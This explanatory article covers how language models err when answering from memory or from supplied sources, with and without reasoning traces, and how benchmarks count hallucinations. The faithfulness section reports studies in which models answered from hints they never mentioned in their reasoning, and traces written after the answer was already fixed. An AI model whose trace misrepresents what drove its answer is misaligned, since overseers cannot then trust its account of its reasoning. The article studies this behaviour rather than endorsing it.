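# Errors in language models' reasoning traces compared with errors in answers from memory and from sources

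## Answering from memory, from sources and with written reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now put factual questions to chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, and some of the answers are wrong. How they go wrong depends a good deal on whether the model answers from what it retained in training or from documents it is given, and on whether it writes out its reasoning first.

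Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text. The model predicts each next word, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the prediction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in the text marks a statement as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare the trained model to autocomplete. Given "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", such a model may well supply a date even if that birthday never occurred in its training text. Later training pushes the model towards correct answers and admitting ignorance, with partial success.

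To answer a question, the model takes the question as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Apart from chance in the picking, only the model's weights and the text so far can affect the next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models perform billions of computations to produce each word, and that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

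Users can change the text a model works from by supplying sources. Without them, the model answers from memory, using only its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from its weights alone. A question it must answer this way is called a closed-book question. When the model has sources, it should give a grounded answer, meaning one based on those documents. Sources are commonly supplied through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection or the web, adds the results to the model's input and has the model answer from them.

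Whether it answers from memory or from sources, a model can first write out intermediate steps. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Any date or subtotal in the trace becomes part of the input for every later word. Users can prompt an ordinary model to write such steps, while developers train a reasoning model to write a long trace before it answers. A hybrid model lets users turn the trace on or off, so researchers can test the same weights with and without it. Some current models offer a range of effort settings instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings on one set of benchmarks, and the output grew from 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting to 143.7 million at the highest.

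The two choices give four ways of answering. The table below applies each to an invented question: how many years did it take to build the Kell Bridge? In this example, work began in 1897 and the bridge opened in 1904, so the right answer is seven. The document, when one is provided, contains those two dates and nothing else about the construction.

| | Answer at once | Reasoning trace, then answer |
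|---|---|---|
| **No source** | "Seven years." Typical error: "Nine years." The model never stored the dates, or did not recall them, and produced a plausible number. | "Work began in 1897 and the bridge opened in 1904. 1904 − 1897 = 7. Seven years." Typical error: "Work began in 1895 and the bridge opened in 1904. 1904 − 1895 = 9. Nine years." The subtraction is sound and the starting date is wrong. |
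| **Source supplied** | "Seven years." Typical error: "Seven years, because floods delayed the work." The document contains nothing about floods. | "The document has 1897 for the start and 1904 for the opening. 1904 − 1897 = 7. Seven years." Typical error: "The document has 1897 and 1904. 1904 − 1897 = 8. Eight years." Both dates are right and the subtraction is wrong. |

"Nine years" is a factual error, a false claim about the world. The statement about the floods is an unsupported claim, one that the designated source does not back, whether or not it is true. The wrong starting date is a premise error, a reasoning step that brings in a false or unsupported fact, and its reuse in the subtraction and the answer is propagation. The bad subtraction is an inference error, a step that does not follow from the steps before it. If a trace arrives at seven but the answer below it is "eight", that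 is an answer–trace mismatch. Each of these errors can also occur outside its cell. For instance, a model with the document in its input can still bring in a date from memory.

### Truth, support and process

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes three standards that an output can fail. Truth is whether the claim is correct, source faithfulness is whether the supplied source supports the claim, and process faithfulness is whether the displayed reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer.

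Whether a statement is true and whether the source supports it are separate questions. Suppose that an engineer called Ada Brandt really did design the Kell Bridge, and that a model told to use only a document that doesn't name her adds her name to its answer. The statement is true but unsupported. If instead the document misprints 1904 as 1907, an answer of "ten years" based on that date is faithful to the source but false. Whether adding Brandt's name counts as an error depends on the task. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into eleven types and applies "baseless information" only where the task requires the output to stick to the given context. On an open question, failing to find a source for a claim proves little, and Yu and colleagues would record the claim as unknown rather than as a pass or a fail.

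A correct answer can also follow false reasoning. For example, a model asked how many years a bridge took to build might write in its trace that work began in 1890, that the bridge opened in 1897, and that 1897 − 1890 = 7. If both dates are wrong but the errors cancel, the answer is still right. A grader who checks only the answer will miss the errors, and a reader may copy the wrong dates from the trace.

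Process faithfulness is the least intuitive of the three, because a trace can fail it without containing a false sentence. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The same paper warns against including something that was not a reason and leaving out something that was. If a user adds "I'm fairly sure it was seven" to the bridge question, the model might write out the correct dates and subtraction but never mention the remark, even though the remark determined its answer. Every statement in that trace is true, but the trace is wrong as an account of why the model answered seven.

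*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two sets of tests, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models frequently answered from a hint in the prompt but didn't mention it in their written reasoning. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives an arithmetic example in which Claude settled on a number first and then worked out steps that would lead to it.

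Unfaithful reasoning does not seem to be a reliable sign of a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scored traces for unfaithfulness, both over the whole trace and for the answer alone, and found no consistent link between either score and the correctness of the answer across its datasets and models. The score for the answer alone did rise with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the trace is faithful, and checking the trace for faithfulness cannot replace checking the answer.

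### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

People often ask a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given. The explanation can look exactly like a reasoning trace, but it had no part in producing the answer because it was written afterwards. The model generates it from the question and the finished answer, as it generates any other text. The explanation may be true and even useful, but it may also be a rationalisation.

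A trace that comes before the answer is part of the input when the model computes the answer, so it can make a difference. Whether it did is a further question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes: information can pass from the prompt through the trace to the answer, or it can go straight from the prompt to the answer and bypass the trace. On the page the two cases may be indistinguishable. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to interfere, for example by altering the trace and watching whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also points to work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) on "performative" reasoning, in which a model goes on writing steps long after its answer is fixed. Those later steps stand before the answer and do no more to produce it than an explanation requested afterwards. (Many users never see the full trace anyway, since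 some providers show a summary or nothing.)

### What an error rate counts

Most studies in this field report a rate of "hallucination", but the word has more than one meaning. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, so its test is whether a statement is true. Yu and colleagues use the word for content that is not supported by the reference the task specifies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that researchers measure incorrectness against a source, real-world facts or an instruction.

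The instructions given to a grader can greatly change the measured error rate. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer 300 questions each, and a human annotator marked every answer that contained a factual error. The annotator found errors in 51% of Mistral-7B's answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the same answers when told to flag anything that the short reference answer did not support, but 59% when told to flag contradictions and false specifics. Most of the difference comes from correct answers that add a true detail. When the researchers removed these details, the share of correct answers that a support-based grader wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The size of the effect also depends on the grader, since Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54% and 52% under the same two instructions.

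Even with a fixed definition, the error rate depends on the denominator. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and abstains on 20. Its error rate is 30% of all questions, 37.5% of the 80 it attempted, or 60% of the 50 it did not answer correctly. All three rates are in use. The table compares this invented model with two real ones, using OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

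| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The ranking depends on the measure. gpt-5-thinking-mini has a slightly lower error rate than the invented model across all questions, but a clearly higher one across attempted questions. o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini on plain accuracy, which gives no credit for declining to answer, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers.

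OpenAI reports errors as a share of all questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives accuracy on attempted questions alongside overall accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions, reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) does much the same, counting refusals among the incorrect responses. This kind of rate is a fair measure of what a model does when it lacks the answer, but a poor guide to how often users will get a wrong answer. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 26% for the much weaker Claude 4.5 Haiku. But Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly and Haiku only 16%, so wrong answers made up about 24% of all questions for Fable 5.1 and about 22%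 for Haiku.

Jackson and colleagues also publish a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The invented model would score 20. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy, which by itself lowers most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly.

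A long answer such as a biography may contain twenty claims, so a single mark for the whole answer is crude. Claim-level precision is the share of claims in an answer that are true, or that the source supports; researchers must specify which. If ten biographies each contain twenty claims, and one claim in each is false, precision is 95%, yet every biography contains an error. Precision also doesn't measure omissions, so an answer with only one correct claim scores 100%. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues therefore record both whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essentials more often than GPT-5 (68.4% against 59.9%) but avoided contradictions less often (57.3% against 64.7%).

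In the FACTS tests, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with a search tool, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% and 63.9%. These differences don't measure how much search helped either model, because the two tests use different questions. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had all failed without search. For the search test, they removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without it. To measure what a source adds, an experiment has to give the same model the same questions with and without the source, and grade both sets of answers by the same standard.

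## Errors in answers from memory

When a model with no source gives the wrong opening date for the Kell Bridge, it may never have stored the date, or it may have stored the date and failed to recall it. Neither failure forces a wrong answer, since the model could have said that it didn't know. A wrong answer therefore usually involves a guess as well. (Sometimes the model has simply learned a falsehood. OpenAI cites studies in which models repeated errors from their training text.)

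The remedy depends on the cause of the error. Storing more facts requires a larger model or more training text, but improving recall may require only different training afterwards or more computation when the model answers. To stop guessing, a model has to decline to answer when it is unsure. A developer can't tell from an accuracy score which of these problems to work on.

### Testing whether a model stored a fact

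In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to separate facts that a model never stored (the empty shelves) from facts that it stored but can't recall (the lost keys). They started from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, since developers very probably train on Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out facts that link two named things, wrote questions about them and used Google Search to remove questions with more than one answer. The researchers then checked by hand the 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and discarded 43. That left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

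One of these facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions about it are:

- Two encoding tests, which supply the Wikipedia text up to the point just before Paterson's name. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, a question asking for the bassist's name replaces the unfinished sentence.
- Four knowledge questions without the passage. Two are direct and ask for the bassist of Love and Money, in different phrasings. Two are reversed and ask which band Paterson formed with the three others.
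- Multiple-choice versions of those four questions.

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with a reasoning trace and eight times without, which came to more than four million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct (right, but too general or too specific) or other, which includes refusals. If c answers to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the model's grade on that question is

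g(q) = c / (c + i)

If a model gives three correct answers, one incorrect answer, two partially correct answers and two refusals, its grade is 3/4, or 0.75. A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 without a reasoning trace on at least one of the two encoding tests. It *knows* the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions.

The formula leaves out refusals, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a perfect grade. WikiProfile can help distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall, but it doesn't measure whether the model guesses when it should decline.

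### What models store and what they recall

Calderon and colleagues sort facts into five profiles by whether the model encodes the fact and whether it can produce it without a reasoning trace or only with one. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without a trace | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
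| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with a trace | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with a trace | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. But Gemini 3 Pro could not directly recall 26% of the facts it was tested on, even though it had encoded them, and the same was true of 34% for GPT-5. (Calderon and colleagues give the range as 25–33% in one place and 26–34% in another.) When models trained to reason wrote a trace first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that the trace mostly helps a model recall what it has stored, rather than work the answer out from other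 facts.

The profiles slightly overstate how well a model does with a trace. Some facts that a model knows without a trace become unknown when it writes one, but the table still counts them under direct recall. The rows for known facts therefore add up to the share that the model knows in at least one mode, which is slightly more than the share it gets right with a trace.

Among the Gemma 3 models, which differ mainly in size, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model has stored far more facts, so there are more that it can fail to recall. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports a strong relationship between size and closed-book accuracy among models with published weights, though accuracy alone can't show whether better storage or better recall is responsible.

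Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the tests are set up. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the rest, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even with no special difficulty in recall. The real tests aren't independent, so this example overstates the effect, but it's a reason not to treat the 26% and 34% as the share of ordinary questions that a model gets wrong through poor recall.

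The direct questions are a fairer comparison because they follow the same order as the passage. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so without the passage it failed at least one question for about one encoded fact in six. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two phrasings in 104 statistical tests, so the wording of the question doesn't explain these failures.

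### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models have long done worse on obscure facts, and results from Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the main difficulty is recalling these facts rather than storing them. Many researchers had attributed the problem to a lack of storage capacity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. A reasoning trace added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points.

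The old explanation seems mostly wrong for large models, at least for facts with a Wikipedia page. It still fits small models such as Gemma 3 4B, which encode far fewer of the rare facts. The contrast for large models may be somewhat less sharp than it looks, because a small drop in the chance of passing one question becomes a large drop in the chance of passing all four. Page visits are also only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in the training text. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models' outward behavior is very similar on rare concepts and on invented ones.

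Errors also depend on the direction of the question. In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails when asked what B is. All but one of the 13 models in WikiProfile did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed, and a trace reduced that gap from 9 points to 2. In the larger models, 40–50% of the facts that a model failed to recall without a trace were missed only when the question was reversed.

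On multiple-choice questions the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed versions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. But a model that had stored only the link from Love and Money to its bassist, Paterson, could also do well on this test, because it could go through the listed bands and check whether Paterson was the bassist of each one.

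### Recalling a fact or inferring it from the passage

The encoding tests supply a passage, typically of 100 words, so a model might sometimes pass by working out the answer from the passage. For example, a passage might read "Work began in 1897 and, after seven years, the Kell Bridge opened in". A model that has never come across the bridge can continue with "1904". Without the passage, it will fail to give the opening date, and writing a trace won't help because it never stored the date. WikiProfile would class this as a recall failure, just as it would if the model had stored the date but couldn't recall it.

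As precautions, Calderon and colleagues ran the encoding tests without a trace and instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to select only answers that a reader could not guess from the passage. They still found nearly complete encoding in the strongest models when they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. This rules out luck as the main explanation, but not inference, because a model can make a short inference without writing anything down and will then give the same answer all eight times. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model evidently can't infer the answer from most passages, though a strong one may be able to infer more. A good control would use passages about events from after a model's training data ends, where any correct completion has to be an inference or a guess.

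Even without that control, the table puts a limit on the possible effect. If Gemini 3 Pro had inferred from the passage every fact counted as a recall failure, the share of facts it never stored would be 12.5% instead of 1.6%. For GPT-5, the share would be about 16% instead of 4%. The facts that a model could state only after writing a trace would be largely unaffected, because it stated those without the passage. They make up 15% of all facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 21% for GPT-5, so a substantial recall problem would remain.

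The opposite mistake, where a model has stored a fact but fails both encoding tests, seems uncommon. For every model, fewer than 0.5% of the facts were ones it knew without a reasoning trace but had apparently not encoded.

A bigger limitation is that the facts come from Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent things and which developers are likely to prioritize in training. A model that has encoded 98% of these facts may still lack many facts about case law, drug interactions or the history of a small town.

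### Why models guess

Language models often answer without indicating that they lack a fact or can't recall it. OpenAI attributes this both to the first stage of training and to what comes after.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose this text states many people's birthdays, some many times, like Einstein's, and others only once, perhaps in an obituary. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next such statement will be about someone new as roughly the share of statements so far whose subject has appeared exactly once. If that share is 20%, about one in five further birthday questions from the same mix will be about a person whose birthday the model never saw. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the missing ones from those it has seen. Because it imitates text full of confident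 dates, it will give a date anyway, and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

OpenAI proves that a pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least the share of one-off statements, minus some corrections. For birthdays and a billion training examples, two of the corrections total about one percentage point, which leaves at least 19% in this example before the remaining correction. That correction depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies (its miscalibration). Pretraining tends to keep this small, because a model whose probabilities were systematically off could improve its imitation by rescaling them.

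The argument also applies to facts other than birthdays. A model that assigns high probability to true statements and low probability to false ones can also be used to test whether a statement is valid. If such a test cannot work well, because the facts are arbitrary or the model is too weak, the model will also make errors when it writes. OpenAI shows that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging an even mix of valid and false statements, again with corrections.

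A chatbot can always make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, and post-training could teach it when to decline. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. OpenAI disagrees, pointing out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know", though such a system would be nearly useless as a chatbot.

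OpenAI argues that this training hasn't done so because the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small p is. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly, guessing on those 40 adds, on average, 4 correct answers and 36 wrong ones.

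| Scoring | Declines on the 40 | Guesses on the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 64 |
| 1 point off for each wrong answer | 60 | 28 |
| 3 points off for each wrong answer | 60 | −44 |

The version that gives 36 wrong answers scores better under the method that most tests use. OpenAI looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10 and may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

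OpenAI proposes that the instructions for each question should state a confidence level t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at 50% confidence and 9 at 90%. (At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) Some exams for people already deduct points this way. OpenAI adds that the prompt should state the penalty and that established benchmarks should adopt it. A single model can then be the best at every confidence level. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to choose a fixed trade-off between answering and declining, and the best choice depends on the penalty.

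Human preferences may have the same effect as benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that the reward system built on their ratings therefore scores confident, fluent answers higher.

The calculation establishes that guessing is the best policy for maximizing a model's score. It doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmark scores, and OpenAI's evidence for that link is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI reprints a comparison in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this explanation. But it also cites work in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common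 misconceptions. Developers can also clearly train a model to decline to answer when they want to, as gpt-5-thinking-mini's many refusals on SimpleQA show.

### Current closed-book scores

AA-Omniscience takes its questions from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, so it covers much more than the prominent facts in WikiProfile. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools.

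The table shows accuracy and abstention for the three highest scores on v1.1 and, for comparison, two earlier Claude models on the original version. The shares of wrong and unanswered questions are calculated from Artificial Analysis' published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates. "Max", "xhigh" and "high" are effort settings, so these models answered from memory with reasoning switched on.

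| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | v1.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | v1.1 | 77% | 13% | 10% | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, accuracy and the share of wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points. As Artificial Analysis notes, the newer model attempts more questions, and the two increases cancel out in the net score. In effect, the extra attempts were right about half the time, and at that rate guessing doesn't raise the score if each wrong answer loses one point. Although v1.1 of the benchmark leaves out the easiest questions, Fable 5.2 got a larger share right than Fable 5.1 and a much smaller share wrong, without declining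 noticeably more often.

Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 with a fallback mechanism, which can pass messages that trip a safety filter to another Claude model, so a few of the answers may not be Fable's. It also found that scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models learned the public questions in training.

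Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1. It gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. But Carbon's net score isn't among the three highest. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have got at most about 66% of the questions right and left roughly a third or more without a full answer. A low rate doesn't imply much knowledge either, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. Fable 5.2 will answer more questions correctly than Carbon but will also get more wrong, so Carbon may well be the better choice for somebody who can look up whatever the model declines to answer.

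Some leaderboards have started to give credit for declining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the company's overall score for models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. The invented model above would earn 11 of those 15 points by declining on the 40 questions it doesn't know, and 6.4 by guessing. That reverses the usual incentive to guess. But the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it rises when a model answers a question correctly instead of declining. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, its rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and its overall score would fall slightly. A plain deduction for each wrong answer, as in the net score, doesn't have this problem.

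## Errors in answers based on sources

A model that can look up a fact doesn't have to guess it, but looking it up can introduce other errors. The system may fail to find the right document, the model may misread the document or depart from it, and a citation may point to a text that doesn't support the claim.

Suppose a truck driver asks a chatbot, "What is the weight limit on the Kell Bridge?" The answer is in a council notice:

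> From 1 March 2021 the weight limit on the Kell Bridge is 18 tonnes. The council's engineer had recommended 12 tonnes because of corrosion. Fire engines are exempt.

An older notice, from 2009, set the limit at 26 tonnes, and the model saw that figure many times in training.

### From the search to the citation

A RAG system first searches for relevant documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?*, an audit of legal research tools, that most systems choose documents by how similar their text is to the question. Typically the software turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. But the 2009 notice resembles the driver's question as closely as the 2021 notice does. The model then answers from the chosen passages,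 and either the model or a separate step attaches citations.

| What fails | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search | It misses the notice, and the model falls back on memory. | "26 tonnes" |
| Relevance | It finds a notice about the Kell Lane footbridge. | "2 tonnes" |
| Date | It finds the 2009 notice. | "26 tonnes" |
| Document | The council's website misprints 18 as 13. | "13 tonnes" |
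| Reading | The model takes the engineer's recommendation for the council's decision. | "12 tonnes" |
| Memory | The model has the 2021 notice but gives the figure it learned in training. | "26 tonnes" |
| Writing | The model adds a penalty that the notice doesn't mention. | "18 tonnes, with a £1,000 fine for heavier vehicles" |
| Citation | The model links to a page about the bridge's history. | "18 tonnes" |

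Three failures lead to "26 tonnes", and each has a different remedy. A developer who sees only the answer can't tell whether to improve the search, remove old notices from the collection or train the model to rely more on its sources. A test that checks only whether answers match their sources would pass the answers based on the 2009 notice and on the misprint.

When the search fails, the model could still decline to answer. An irrelevant document can lead the model to answer wrongly even when it knew the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models disregarded what they had learned in over 60% of cases when the input contained other text, relevant or not.

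An answer can also leave out information from the source. "18 tonnes" is a complete answer for the truck driver but not for a fire crew. Xu and colleagues count an omission as an error only if the task requires a complete account of the source.

### Contradictions and unsupported additions

Researchers call an error intrinsic if the answer contradicts the source, as "12 tonnes" does, and extrinsic if the answer adds something the source neither states nor implies, such as the £1,000 fine. The terms don't identify what caused the error. "26 tonnes" contradicts the 2021 notice, so it is intrinsic whether the model misread the notice or ignored it.

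In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people look for both kinds of error in summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The summaries came from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. Some of its passages are designed to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. The researchers wanted hard cases because software can catch obvious errors, so they ran five automatic detectors on the summaries and selected passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, then marked every suspect phrase. At least two annotators read each summary, and they discussed disagreements afterwards. The final set has 660 summaries of 66 passages.

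The annotators used three labels:

- *Questionable* means that people may disagree about whether the phrase is an error. For example, the passage has a train running 2 hours 45 minutes late and the summary makes it "almost 3 hours".
- *Benign* means that the phrase clearly goes beyond the passage, but that general knowledge or common sense supports it and a reader would accept it. From a sentence about the price of Tesla's Model S, a summary might state that Tesla makes the car.
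- *Unwanted* covers the remaining errors, both intrinsic and extrinsic. If the passage is "I ate the pizza", a summary in which the writer threw it away is intrinsic. If the passage mentions only ordering a pizza, calling it "yummy" is extrinsic.

Each summary takes the worst label that any of its phrases received. The table gives the results for four models and the average over all ten, calculated from the published rates.

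| | Unwanted | Questionable | Benign | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 13% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 13% | 21% | 16% |
| Command-R | 74% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Average of ten models | 56% | 10% | 10% | 23% |

These rates are far higher than users would see in ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose hard passages and the models date from 2024. Comparing results across labels is more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models if only unwanted errors count, but ties for seventh if questionable and benign ones count too. The same change moves GPT-3.5-Turbo from second to first.

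The ranking changes because a true addition, such as the bridge's opening date in an answer based on the notice, passes a test of truth but fails a test of faithfulness to the source. The stricter standard of faithfulness is useful because the model took the date from memory, where it could just as easily have found a wrong one, and a reader who sees the notice cited will assume that it supports the whole sentence. People who ask for a summary of a contract or a patient's file need that standard, though someone who only wants to know about the bridge may be glad of the date.

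A statement that contradicts its source can also be true. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is correct but unfaithful to it.

Even specialists find it hard to distinguish benign errors from unwanted ones. The annotators accepted a summary that called *Finding Dory* a film, although the passage mentioned only its directors and screenplay. They marked another as unwanted for adding that 77,984 "confirmed cases" in China and elsewhere in February 2020 were cases of a disease, which seems just as safe an inference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.75 when they separated clean summaries from unwanted errors, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

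Longer passages didn't generally lead to more errors. Some models did worse on short ones, and Bao and colleagues found that in a sample of those errors, models had often padded the summary with details from outside the passage. But half the passages in the underlying leaderboard have fewer than about 185 words, so these findings may not hold for long documents.

### When memory and the source disagree

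To study how models handle a source that contradicts what they learned, researchers put a false statement in the input, ask about it and record which version the model gives. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used prompts that, for example, state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. They made 47,299 such prompts by pairing 218 countries with other countries' capitals. They added questions about five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book, and tested 31 open models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights.

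Since the statement in the input is always false, these experiments measure which side wins, not whether the right side wins.

On average, the models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time. Larger models did so more often, partly because they have memorized more facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't say who wrote any of the books in the test, even without a conflicting source, so they followed the source because they had no memorized answer to give. Models also gave the memorized answer more often for countries that people write about a lot, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.

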